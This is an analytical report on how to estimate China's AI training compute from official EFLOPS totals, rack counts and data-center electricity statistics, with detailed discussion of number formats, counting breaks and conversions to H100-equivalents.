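# Estimating China's AI Training Compute from Electricity and Data-Center Statistics

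## What analysts are trying to measure and the units they use

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers do to build an AI model. Developers pass huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model, often on many thousands of specialized chips, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. The number of these chips a country can use for training limits how many large models it can train and how big they can be. Outsiders do not know this limit for China because the state does not publish how many AI chips the country has, where they are or how much of their time goes to training.

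Outsiders want to know how much AI compute China has mainly because of export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the strongest AI chips to China since October 2022. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the China-policy newsletter ChinaTalk to count the chips, argues that without a credible figure nobody can tell how well those restrictions work. Any future agreement between governments to limit AI training would face the same problem, since each side would want to check the other's chips.

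China publishes many statistics that bear on AI training, but they don't measure the amount of training directly. Gao's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026) summarizes the National Data Administration's report on 2025, which gives 13.73 million standard racks of computing facilities, 42 clusters in the ten-thousand-chip class, and 1.59 million PFLOPS of "intelligent computing power", the official term for the summed peak speed of installed AI chips. The National Energy Administration's monthly power release, *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), puts the electricity use of internet data services at 9.9 billion kilowatt-hours in October 2026. To estimate the amount of training from any of these figures, an analyst has to supply several ratios that China does not publish.

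Peak speed is also a rate, measured in operations per second, while the compute used to train a model is a total number of operations. Chips with a combined peak speed of one EFLOPS (10^18 operations per second) would perform 8.64 × 10^22 operations in a day at full speed. At a third of that speed, they would perform about 2.9 × 10^22.

### Chips owned, powered, working and training

"China's compute" can mean the chips that Chinese organizations own, those they have installed and switched on, those in use at a given moment, or those training models. Each group is part of the one before it, and most disputes about the total are partly about which group is meant.

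Trade and company records capture ownership. ChinaTalk added up chips bought legally, smuggled in and made in China, without deducting those that have since burned out. It also included chips that Chinese companies use remotely in data centers abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. Those chips belong in an account of what Chinese developers can do, but they don't appear in Chinese power statistics because they draw no electricity in China.

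The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), has also estimated computing power from sales. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* calculates intelligent computing power by multiplying each year's AI server shipments by the average speed of a server that year, then adding up the results over six years. A server counts in full for those six years whether or not anyone has installed it. For 2021, the white paper gives a shipment-based total of 202 EFLOPS for all computing equipment and a separate total of 140 EFLOPS for equipment in data centers and AI computing centers. The gap shows how much counts of purchases and counts of facilities can differ, but it doesn't measure idle machines, because both totals include ordinary servers and many servers work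 outside data centers.

MIIT's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), a manual for energy-efficiency inspectors, has the best official definition for equipment that is switched on. It counts a cabinet as in effective use only if the equipment in it has power and is running. A running server can still be idle, so the rack fill rate (the share of racks with equipment in them) differs from compute utilization (the share of computing capacity doing work). The scoring scheme for China's green data center awards, *2025年度国家绿色数据中心评价指标体系*, also treats the two separately, with 4 points out of 100 for rack fill and 3 for the load on computing equipment, compared with 40 for electrical efficiency.

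Working chips are used for training, but also for inference (running finished models for users), scientific simulation and other work. MIIT's inspection form has fields for the purpose of a data center's equipment and for its proportions of CPU and GPU servers. AI training and AI inference are separate options for the purpose, alongside cloud services, finance and "mixed". The ministry should therefore have at least a rough label for every facility that has filled in the form, but the national totals are not broken down by use.

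As an invented example, suppose a country owns 100,000 AI chips and has 80,000 of them switched on. If those are busy half the time, they do the work of 40,000 chips running constantly. If 40% of that work is training, that is equivalent to 16,000 chips training full time. Using the ownership figure as a training figure would overstate training compute about sixfold, even though every number in the calculation is correct.

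### From the electricity meter to the calculation

Electricity enters a data center through a grid connection, where the utility meters it for billing. National power statistics record consumption at this point and sort it by the customer's industry. The closest category, internet data services, does not cover all data centers.

Electricity passes from the meter through transformers and then splits. Some of it powers chillers, pumps, fans and lighting. The rest goes to the computing equipment through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS (batteries and electronics that keep the machines running during a power cut). The transformers and the UPS both lose some energy as heat. MIIT's manual calls for meters on the low-voltage side of the transformers, on the feed from the backup generators and at the UPS output. The transformer and generator readings give the whole site's energy use, and the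 UPS reading gives roughly the computing equipment's use. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the site's use divided by the computing equipment's use, measured continuously over a full year.

MIIT's vice minister Xiong Jijun gave a national average PUE of 1.42 for mid-2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). At that ratio, about 30% of the electricity does not reach the computing equipment. The inspections behind such measurements favor large sites. The inspection manual covers large and very large data centers plus other heavy users, with a suggested threshold of 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average draw of about 1.1 megawatts.

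Public data become scarce past the UPS. AI servers may share one supply with ordinary servers, storage systems and network switches. Inside an AI server, the AI chips take most of the power, but processors, memory, network cards and fans also take some. EFLOPS totals are sums of the chips' rated peak speeds, so producing them requires no electricity measurements. In real training, the chips run well below their ratings because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Only the operator's logs record how much useful arithmetic the chips did.

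Power statistics therefore describe the start of the chain and capacity statistics a point near its end. To compare them, an analyst needs the PUE, the AI servers' share of the equipment load, and the power required per unit of peak speed. China publishes a national average for the PUE, but the other two figures have to come from other sources.

### The units

| Unit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
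| EFLOPS | 10^18 arithmetic operations per second; 1,000 PFLOPS | 1.59 million PFLOPS is 1,590 EFLOPS |
| FP16 and FP32 | Formats that store a number in 16 or 32 binary digits | An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and about 67 trillion in FP32 |
| H100-equivalent | Chips whose summed peak speed equals that of one H100 | 1 EFLOPS in FP16 is about 1,011 H100-equivalents |
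| Standard rack | 2.5 kW of equipment power | One cabinet rated at 40 kW is 16 standard racks |
| PUE | A site's total electricity divided by that of its computing equipment | 142 kWh in total and 100 kWh at the equipment is a PUE of 1.42 |
| Average load | Electricity used over a period divided by the hours in it | 9.9 billion kWh over October's 744 hours is 13.3 GW |

The number format causes the most trouble. Most training arithmetic can be done at low precision, and chip makers have built circuits that run FP16 many times faster than FP32. One EFLOPS is about 1,000 H100s in FP16 but about 15,000 in FP32, so a total reported without its format could mean either. (The FP16 count uses Nvidia's figure for "dense" arithmetic; Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high that assumes the chip can skip certain zeros.)

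CAICT's 2022 white paper converted its AI totals to FP32, while official totals in 2026 are in FP16. For example, Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) gives an end-June figure of 2,185 EFLOPS in FP16. English versions tend to omit the format. Gao's Chinese summary of the National Data Administration's report labels the 1.59 million PFLOPS as FP16, but the English summary from the trade-promotion body CCPIT (2026) gives the same number without the label. Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors* (2026) also gives the September total of 2,592 EFLOPS without the format.

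Omitting the number format from a compute figure can lead to very misleading comparisons. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared an MIIT total of 1,882 EFLOPS with China's entries in the Top500 list of supercomputers. The MIIT figure is a sum of peak ratings, almost certainly in FP16, for AI chips all over the country. The Top500 ranks machines by measured speed in FP64, a more precise format, and lists only machines whose owners submit results. The ratio between the two figures therefore has little meaning.

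The formula in MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) calculates "computing power" by adding general-purpose, intelligent (AI) and supercomputing capacity, so a total labelled "computing power" without the word "intelligent" covers more than AI.

H100-equivalents avoid some of this because they put different chips on one scale, but they suit questions about training better than questions about inference. ChinaTalk's example is the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under the export rules. By peak speed, an H20 is worth about 0.15 of an H100, so 100,000 of them make 15,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has unusually fast memory and is arguably better than the H100 for serving finished models. ChinaTalk also calculates its equivalents from 8-bit speeds instead of FP16. This makes no difference for the H20 and the older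 A100, which, like the H100, run 8-bit arithmetic at twice their FP16 speed, but it can for some other chips.

A standard rack is a unit of electrical capacity, not a physical cabinet. MIIT's manual converts the rated power of cabinets into standard racks but calculates the fill rate from physical cabinets, so multiplying a national rack total by a fill rate mixes two units. For example, a hall with 100 empty 2.5 kW cabinets and 100 full 40 kW cabinets has a fill rate of 50%, but the full cabinets account for 94% of its power capacity. The Chinese term for the fill rate, 上架率, can also mislead in translation. The English version of MIIT's 2023 plan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses "availability rate", which sounds like uptime, and Beijing Municipal Government's *名词解释*, a glossary, gives a data center's "utilization rate" as a synonym.

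### Who publishes what

MIIT, the main source for capacity data, publishes national figures for standard racks in use, intelligent computing power, storage and average PUE, often in speeches and at press conferences, with little explanation of method. CAICT explains more of the method. Its server shipment data come from the market-research firms IDC and Gartner, so part of what looks like official Chinese data began as commercial estimates.

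The National Data Administration's annual Digital China report includes some of the same statistics, covering racks, large clusters and computing capacity in PFLOPS. Figures from the data bodies and MIIT do not always match. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the director of the National Institute of Data Development put capacity at the end of June 2026 at 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS), about 10% above the 2,185 EFLOPS figure for the same date.

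The National Energy Administration publishes monthly electricity consumption by broad sector, with a line for internet data services. The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, comments on the monthly numbers and issues an annual report with a forecast. Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) gives a forecast of 5% to 6% growth in 2026 for the whole country's electricity use, of which data centers are only a small part.

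Provinces and cities choose which figures to publish, and those figures are rarely comparable. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) lists 284 operating data centers and 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, including 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power. For electricity use in Jiangsu, CCTV News' *前10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7% 制造业不断向新而行* (2026) gives only a growth rate, 23.15% for internet data services in October. For Gui'an New Area in Guizhou, it gives a quantity, 3.367 billion kilowatt-hours used by data centers in the first ten months of 2026. Gui'an is a core site of East Data West Computing, a program that *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) describes as steering new data centers toward the west of the country.

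## Official totals of China's AI computing power

China's official totals are the most direct evidence of its AI computing power because they are reported in EFLOPS and don't have to be estimated from electricity use. Reported intelligent computing power rose almost 29-fold, from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 2,592 in September 2026, but a large part of that rise came in a single quarter, when officials changed how they count.

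A short news article is often the fullest public record of a total. The figure of 90 EFLOPS appears in the National Data Resource Survey Working Group's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, a report on a government survey of data resources, and in China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025), which credits it to MIIT. The March 2025 figure of 748 EFLOPS comes from People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the March 2026 total, and Zhou and Tang's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) gives the June 2026 total. The 2030 target is part of MIIT's new five-year plan for the communications sector, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Rack counts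 usually come from the same announcements, but the end-2024 count comes from the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025).

| Date | Intelligent computing power (EFLOPS) | Publisher | Number format | Standard racks (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-2024 | 90, within a total of 280 | MIIT and the National Data Administration | FP32 | Over 9 |
| March 2025 | 748 | MIIT | Not stated | 10.43 |
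| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | Not stated; FP16 by implication | 10.85 |
| September 2025 | About 1,054 | Calculated from a growth rate in Xinhua | FP16 by implication | – |
| End-2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | FP16 | 13.73 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | Not stated | – |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | FP16 | – |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Official data in Xinhua | Not stated | – |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | MIIT | Not stated | – |

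### The break between 90 and 748 EFLOPS

If these figures all measured the same thing, operators added 658 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025 and only 40 in the second. At the H100's FP32 speed, 658 EFLOPS is about 9.8 million H100s. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), a successor to its 2022 white paper, reports that 330,000 AI servers were shipped in China in 2023. At eight chips per server, that would be about 2.6 million chips, many much weaker than an H100. The number of standard racks grew by no more than 16% in the first quarter of 2025.

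Much of the jump comes from a change in number format. The National Data Administration labels the 280 EFLOPS total as FP32 and credits the data to itself, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. CAICT also gives MIIT's total for the end of 2023, 230 EFLOPS, in FP32. But when Zhou and Tang reported on an MIIT press conference in July 2026, they gave the 2,185 EFLOPS total in FP16, up 177% from a year earlier. That growth rate implies an earlier total of 789 EFLOPS, almost exactly the 788 that Huanqiu reported for June 2025, so MIIT must regard that figure as FP16 too. The March 2025 figure is almost certainly also in FP16, since it comes from the same ministry and is only 5% lower than June's.

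The effect of number format on a total depends on the chips included. Nvidia's V100 is about 8 times faster in FP16 than in FP32, the A100 is 16 times faster, the H100 about 15 times and the H20 a little over 3 times. The average for a national mix of old and new chips could well be 8, in which case switching from FP32 to FP16 would by itself raise a total of 90 EFLOPS to 720.

Before 2025, however, officials may have used ratings for a mode such as TF32, which recent Nvidia chips use to process 32-bit data at reduced precision and half the FP16 speed. If so, the move to FP16 would only have doubled the total, and the remaining fourfold increase would have to come from counting more equipment.

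CAICT's shipment count puts China's AI servers at 289 EFLOPS at the end of 2023, converted to FP32. Computing centers had only about 69 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power at the time, based on the 30% share in the data resource survey. The facility count therefore missed about three-quarters of the shipped AI capacity, perhaps because those servers were in company offices and laboratories or went unreported. Very little of the jump from 90 to 748 EFLOPS can have been new construction, but CAICT's formulas do not include the conversion factor, so it is unclear how much came from the change in number format and how much from wider coverage.

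A third possibility is that the old total already mixed formats. Shenzhen's targets for 2025, published by the financial news site CNStock, are 14 EFLOPS of general computing in FP32, 25 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in FP16 and 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing in FP64. Adding them gives 41 EFLOPS, which isn't a measure of capacity in any single format. The national increase from 90 to 748 EFLOPS would be much harder to explain if the 90 had been in FP16 all along, but the National Data Administration's FP32 label on the total is evidence against that.

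Some articles mix figures from before and after the break. People's Posts and Telecommunications News describes the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of China's total computing power. That would make the total 2,137 EFLOPS, over seven times the figure from three months earlier. The 35% probably comes from the government's 2023 action plan, which in CSET's translation sets a goal of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35% of it. That share would be 105 EFLOPS, which is a sensible goal on the old basis but about a seventh of the 748 figure.

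The same newspaper article reports that the eight national computing hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025, of which 80.8%, or 174 EFLOPS, was intelligent computing power. This is hard to reconcile with either figure for the entire country, since it is nearly twice the old one but less than a quarter of the new one.

Others have mistaken the break for growth. The Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) compares 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 with 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 and calls the difference a "significant increase". That would be a 776% increase in six months, whereas the article's headline forecasts growth of a little over 40% for the whole year.

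Analysts who need a long trend should keep the two series separate. The old series grew modestly. Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023) put total computing power at 197 EFLOPS in August 2023, and the total reached 230 by the end of that year and 280 by the end of 2024. The intelligent computing portion grew by about 30% in 2024, from roughly 69 EFLOPS to 90. These older figures can't be safely converted into H100-equivalents. Dividing 90 EFLOPS by the H100's FP16 speed gives 91,000 chips, while dividing by its FP32 speed gives 1.3 million. The second number is higher than the later and larger FP16 totals imply for mid-2025.

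### The IDC and Inspur estimates

The market-research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur publish their own estimates of China's intelligent computing power, which show no such leap. People's Daily's *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号* (2025) gives their figure for 2024 as 725.3 EFLOPS, up 74.1% from the year before. MIIT's figure for March 2025 is 3% higher, so by then the official series had moved to about the level of the commercial one.

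This agreement supports the size of the new official figures but doesn't independently confirm it, because CAICT's estimates use IDC's data on server shipments. If MIIT relied on similar data when it set up the new series, the two would match even if the shipment data were wrong.

The official totals have since risen above IDC and Inspur's forecasts. IDC and Inspur forecast 1,037.3 EFLOPS for 2025, but the official figure for the end of that year was 53% higher, at 1,590 EFLOPS. Zhou Zhengang, a vice president of IDC China, expected the 2026 total to be double that of 2024, or about 1,450 EFLOPS. The official total was already higher than that at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, close to the 2,781.9 that IDC and Inspur had forecast for 2028.

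The forecast may have been too low. It dates from early 2025 and already included an increase in expected annual growth for 2023 to 2028, from 33.9% to 46.2%, because demand had exceeded expectations. The official count may also have included more facilities. A forecast can't show which of these happened, so it matters how officials collect the data.

### How officials compile the totals

CAICT explains its method most clearly, giving separate totals for shipments and facilities. Its shipment total for the end of 2023 is 435 EFLOPS in FP32, made up of 289.4 from AI servers, 140.4 from ordinary servers and 5.1 from supercomputers. Its facility total, which it takes from MIIT, is the 230 EFLOPS mentioned above.

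The shipment method misses few machines, but it counts uninstalled servers and covers a wide range of equipment. CAICT's definition of an AI server includes machines with GPUs, chips designed for one type of AI task, or FPGAs (chips that users can reconfigure for a particular job), whether for training or inference. The total therefore includes servers with a few small inference cards, which would be of little use for training a large model.

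Facility counts are closer to what analysts want, but they depend on operators reporting their equipment. CAICT seems to have had trouble with this reporting. In its 2024 blue book, it dropped facility computing power from its provincial index, citing data availability and representativeness as the reasons for changing its list of indicators.

The 280 EFLOPS figure may not come from the data resource survey, although the survey had 14,400 valid responses and included computing centers. A footnote in the National Data Resource Survey Working Group's report credits the figure to the website of the Digital China Summit, a government conference, while a later chart credits the survey. Several official reports may therefore give the same number only because one copied it from another.

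Since 2025, officials have been moving toward monitoring computing power directly. According to Huanqiu, by August 2025 MIIT's China Computing Power Platform had connected ten provincial-level platforms: Shanxi, Liaoning, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Henan, Qinghai, Ningxia and Xinjiang. Beijing, Guangdong, Hebei, Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, which all have major data centers, were not among them. Zhou and Tang report that by July 2026 an MIIT official was describing an automated national monitoring system that uses the platform. In September, the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide.

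Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) describes one of the National Data Administration's own data sources, a national trial platform that monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can schedule work on 110,000 PFLOPS of capacity. That is 110 EFLOPS, about 7% of the intelligent computing power in the end-2025 total.

The best indication of coverage is a statement by Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen. He told a conference in July 2026 that 70% of the country's computing resources were in a single live database, according to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The National Data Administration uses this database, which shows the operating status of each computing center.

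Live monitoring should make it easier to tell whether equipment is switched on. It is less useful for checking the EFLOPS figure, because a machine's peak speed comes from its specification sheet and the person entering it still has to choose the number format.

### How much growth could come from wider coverage

What Gao's 70% implies for the June 2026 total of 2,185 EFLOPS depends on how officials calculate that total. They may add an estimate for facilities outside the database, in which case up to 30% of the total, about 656 EFLOPS, doesn't come from live data. Or they may report only what the database contains. The true total would then be about 3,120 EFLOPS, and the official total would keep rising as more facilities joined the database, even if nobody installed another chip. It is also possible that MIIT's total doesn't use this database at all, and Gao was talking about computing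 resources in general, so the share for AI chips could be higher or lower than 70%.

Reported growth is real growth multiplied by the change in coverage. The official total rose 177% between June 2025 and June 2026, to 2.77 times its earlier level. If coverage rose from 50% to 70% over that year, the real increase was 98%. If it doubled from 35% to 70%, the real increase was only 39%. These starting percentages are hypothetical, since nobody has published one for 2025. But if MIIT uses the platform for the total, coverage likely widened somewhat, because the platform went from ten provinces in August 2025 to the whole country within about a year.

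The official totals may have begun to cover more computing power at the end of 2025. The quarterly additions from July 2025 to September 2026 were 266, 536, 292, 303 and 407 EFLOPS. The largest came in the fourth quarter of 2025, when the source changes from MIIT to the National Data Administration. Figures from the data bodies can be higher than MIIT's, and the two totals for June 2026 differ by about 10%. If the same gap existed at the end of 2025, MIIT's total would have been about 1,450 EFLOPS, and the additions would become 266, 394, 434, 303 and 407. This would remove the spike, but growth would still be very fast.

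The rack counts began growing faster at about the same time. China had 8.1 million standard racks at the end of 2023 and just over 9 million a year later, an increase of about 11%. Between June and December 2025, the count rose 27%, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million. The extra 2.88 million racks correspond to 7.2 gigawatts of equipment power. China may well have built this many racks during an AI boom, but the official wording also changed. The National Data Administration's report for 2024 counts racks in computing centers (算力中心), while its report for 2025, in Gao's summary, counts racks in computing facilities (算力设施), which could be a broader category.

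Chip purchases and construction have clearly increased, and growth remains substantial even under the less favorable assumptions above. The evidence does not show that the recent growth comes mainly from changes in what is counted, but the official growth rates of 177% and 146% are probably best treated as upper limits until someone publishes a series for a fixed group of facilities.

MIIT's target implies much slower growth from here. Capacity has to grow about 37% a year to get from 2,592 EFLOPS in September 2026 to 9,800 at the end of 2030. The ministry may expect some of the recent growth to be temporary, or it may have picked a target it can be sure of beating.

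### From EFLOPS to H100-equivalents

The conversion is one division by the H100's dense FP16 speed. For the 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, it gives

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

The June 2026 total comes to 2.2 million and the September one to 2.6 million. MIIT's target for 2030 would be 9.9 million.

H100-equivalents measure computing power, not the number of chips. Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a large AI computer, contains 384 Huawei chips but counts as about 303 H100s because its rated speed is 300 PFLOPS. A country with many older or weaker chips could have several times as many chips as H100-equivalents.

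The largest risk of overstatement is in the chip ratings, because chip makers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because they assume the chip skips zeros. If every operator in China had reported sparse speeds, the corrected June 2026 total would be 1.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.2 million. If a quarter of the reported total came from sparse speeds, the corrected total would be 1.9 million.

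Figures for 8-bit arithmetic would cause a similar error. The Henan government's article quotes Chen Zhi of the chip maker Moore Threads as saying that FP8, an 8-bit format, doubles computing efficiency. DeepSeek has adapted a model to an FP8 variant intended for the next generation of Chinese chips. As 8-bit training spreads, suppliers have more reason to quote the larger 8-bit figures. In the People's Posts and Telecommunications News article, Tecorigin offers a cabinet of 256 chips with "up to 80 PFLOPS of inference performance" but doesn't give the number format. The cabinet would add 80 PFLOPS to a national total in FP16 if the figure is for FP16, but perhaps only 40 if it is for an 8-bit format.

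Peak speed also overstates the useful output of chips that are hard to use well. A developer may get a smaller share of the rated speed from a Chinese chip with less mature software than from an H100, so two clusters with the same EFLOPS could do different amounts of training. The official totals also count installed chips at their full rated speed even if they are broken, switched off or waiting for work. MIIT published a rack fill rate of 71.4% with its June 2026 total, but it didn't say whether chips without power count toward the EFLOPS.

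Other errors make the total too low. If officials report only the facilities they monitor, and those facilities hold 70% of the computing power, the June 2026 figure would rise to about 3.2 million H100-equivalents. Operators with smuggled chips have a reason not to declare them. The totals also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The official total for June 2026 is compatible with about 1.1 million to 3.2 million H100-equivalents. The low end applies if all the ratings are for sparse computation, and the high end applies if the total covers only 70% of China's computing power. Neither extreme is likely, so the central figure of 2.2 million is a reasonable starting point, but it needs checking against electricity use and independent chip counts.

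### The "dark compute" comparison

The "dark compute" article in The Star, republished from the South China Morning Post in April 2026, suggested that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than public records show. It said MIIT's total of 1,882 EFLOPS was over 6,000 times the combined computing power of China's Top500 entries, which implies that those entries total only about 0.3 EFLOPS.

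The article acknowledged that the two figures are not directly comparable and tried to correct for the number format. It estimated that 1,882 EFLOPS would be between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard. Dividing by 8 to 16 like this is about right for converting FP16 to FP32 on many Nvidia chips. But the Top500 uses FP64, which many AI chips handle badly. An H20, for example, is almost 150 times faster in FP16 than in FP64, so the adjusted figure is probably still much too high.

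El Capitan, the American supercomputer ranked first on the Top500 list, shows how much the counting method matters. Its Top500 score is about 1.8 EFLOPS. It contains over 44,000 AMD chips, each with a peak FP16 speed of about 980 trillion operations per second, so it would count as more than 40 EFLOPS under China's method of adding up peak ratings, over 20 times its score. Secrecy doesn't explain this gap, because the machine's details are public.

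The rest of the gap comes mostly from which machines each figure includes, since the owners of most commercial AI data centers never submit results to the Top500. China has also withheld its best supercomputers from the Top500, as the list's co-founder Jack Dongarra told the South China Morning Post in 2023, but these account for a small amount of computing power. CAICT, which also used a Chinese supercomputer ranking and information from manufacturers, put all of China's supercomputers at 5.1 EFLOPS in FP32 at the end of 2023. That is about 16 times the total implied by the Top500, and some of the difference comes from the number format.

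CAICT's figures also allow a fairer comparison because they convert AI servers and supercomputers to the same format. At the end of 2023, China's AI servers had about 57 times the computing power of its supercomputers. CAICT's shares of the world totals give a ratio of about 28 for the United States, which publishes far more about its machines. Because AI servers have much more computing power than supercomputers in both countries, MIIT's total would be far larger than China's Top500 total even if China had submitted every supercomputer it owns.

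## National statistics on data-center electricity use

Electricity figures don't depend on chip ratings, so they can help check the EFLOPS totals. But China has no single figure for data-center electricity use. The available figures for 2025 range from about 78 to 196 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each), or 9 to 22 GW of average load. The lowest comes from the only monthly series, which probably excludes more than half of the country's data-center load.

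### The monthly series for internet data services

The National Energy Administration's electricity data for internet data services are the most recent evidence. Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026) gives 49.4 TWh for the first half of 2026, up 44% from a year earlier. This is an average load of 11.4 GW over the 4,344 hours from January to June. The category used 9.8 TWh in September, an average load of 13.6 GW, and its average load in October was 13.3 GW.

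Levels for earlier years mostly have to be calculated from later figures. Wu Liqiang of the China Electricity Council said that electricity use in the first half of 2026 was close to the total for all of 2024, which puts 2024 at about 50 TWh. Use in the first half of 2026 was 49.4 TWh, up 44% from a year earlier, which gives 34.3 TWh for the first half of 2025. The growth rates Xinhua reported for September 2026 (35.4%) and October 2026 (34.7%) imply about 7.3 TWh in each of those months a year earlier. If the other four months of the second half were similar, the category used about 78 TWh in 2025, an average of 8.9 GW.

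The total for 2026 so far also has to be estimated, because the press reported the agency's cumulative figures only as growth rates (41.6% for the first nine months and 40.8% for the first ten). Consumption in the first half of the year plus September and October was 69.1 TWh. If July and August were both close to September's level, the ten-month total is about 89 TWh.

The two cumulative rates provide a check on this. If X is the total for January to September 2025, then

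1.416X + 9.9 = 1.408(X + 7.35),

where 7.35 TWh is the figure for October 2025. This gives an X of about 56 TWh and a ten-month total for 2026 of about 89 TWh again. The close match is partly luck, since rounding in the growth rates alone could move the answer by 10% or more.

Growth in this category has slowed since the first half, but October's load was still about 3.4 GW higher than a year earlier. Electricity use grew about 35%, while official intelligent computing power grew 146% in the year to September. Both rates can be right, because the electricity category includes ordinary cloud servers and storage, and newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Still, the growth in electricity use isn't enough to confirm that AI capacity more than doubled.

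### The figures for all computing centers

At a meeting on AI and energy that it held in Shenzhen on May 26, 2026, the National Energy Administration said that China's computing centers (算力中心) had used 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of national consumption (Liao, 2026, *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*). People's Daily reported the next day that the figure was also in the agency's first annual report on AI and energy. The total is equivalent to an average load of 19.4 GW.

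The same agency's published figures imply about 78 TWh for internet data services and 170 TWh for computing centers in the same year. The gap was similar in 2024. Caixin's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid* (2025) puts all data centers at 140 TWh that year, 2.8 times the roughly 50 TWh for internet data services.

The highest figure for 2025 is 196 TWh, an average of 22.4 GW. Zhao, Fan and Han (2026) report in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* that computing consumed this much electricity, up from 82.4 TWh in 2019. They then cite a CAICT forecast for "this figure", so the whole series is probably CAICT's, though they don't give a source for the 196 TWh itself. One of their numbers for 2019 must be wrong. They put the 82.4 TWh at 1.3% of national consumption, which implies a total of about 6,300 TWh, but China used about 7,200 TWh that year.

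The agencies' different terms don't explain the 26 TWh gap between their figures of 170 and 196 TWh. Dagong Credit (2026), a Chinese rating agency, cites what appears to be the same CAICT forecast but applies it to "computing centers", the National Energy Administration's term. CAICT may include smaller server rooms, or calculate consumption from equipment rather than meter readings. The news accounts of the two figures don't describe a method for either.

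Sinolink Securities' *算电协同纳入国家战略，算力斜率陡峭、AI 电力需求高增* (2026), a stockbroker's report, gives a third figure for data centers in 2025, 193.3 TWh, but the labels on its own charts show that this is the electricity use of the entire information transmission, software and IT services sector. That sector includes mobile networks and software companies' offices, but not the server rooms of banks or factories. The figure therefore doesn't confirm the 196 TWh, although it is close and is also 1.9% of national consumption.

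The sector's figures also differ from CAICT's in earlier years. Working back through Sinolink's growth rates gives about 114 TWh for the sector in 2020. If the sector had used 82.4 TWh in 2019, it would have grown 39% in one year, more than twice as fast as in any year on Sinolink's chart. The two series therefore seem to be separate and to be close in 2025 by chance.

The official rack count fits the broader figures, 170 and 196 TWh, better than the narrow one, 78 TWh. China had 10.85 million standard racks in June 2025, with a combined rated equipment power of 27.1 GW. At the national average PUE of 1.42, 170 TWh a year would supply the equipment with an average of 13.7 GW, or about half its rated power. The 196 TWh figure would imply 58%, and 78 TWh only 23%. An average of half is plausible because some racks are empty and servers seldom draw their full rated power. An average of 23% would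 be hard to reconcile with the 71.4% fill rate that MIIT reported a year later.

### How the industrial classification divides data centers

Power statistics group customers by industry, so the coverage of the monthly series depends on how China classifies data centers. The National Bureau of Statistics' standard classification, GB/T 4754-2017, has three nested categories with similar names. The widest is the information transmission, software and IT services sector. One of its three divisions is internet and related services, which includes the category internet data services (code 6450).

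The National Bureau of Statistics defines internet data services as services based on internet technology, such as big-data processing, cloud storage, cloud computing and blockchain. This clearly includes companies that sell cloud computing, but it is less clear whether it includes companies that store or process data for clients in other ways. Until 2017, the standard had one category for data processing and storage. The revision moved part of it to internet data services and another part to "information processing and storage support services" (code 6550), in the software division. Data centers classified under code 6550 would not appear in the monthly series.

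The general rules in GB/T 4754-2017 suggest that most other data centers are classified under the industry of the organization that runs them. An organization with several lines of business belongs to the industry of its main activity, normally the one that contributes most to its value added. The standard also defines "ancillary activities" as those that support an organization's main business and provide nothing to outsiders. A bank's own server room fits that definition, so its electricity use should count under banking.

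| Data center | Likely category | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by a cloud computing company | Internet data services | Documented in the definition |
| Stores or processes data for clients | Internet data services, or information processing and storage support | Both categories documented, boundary inferred |
| Owned by a telecom operator | Telecommunications | Inferred from main activity |
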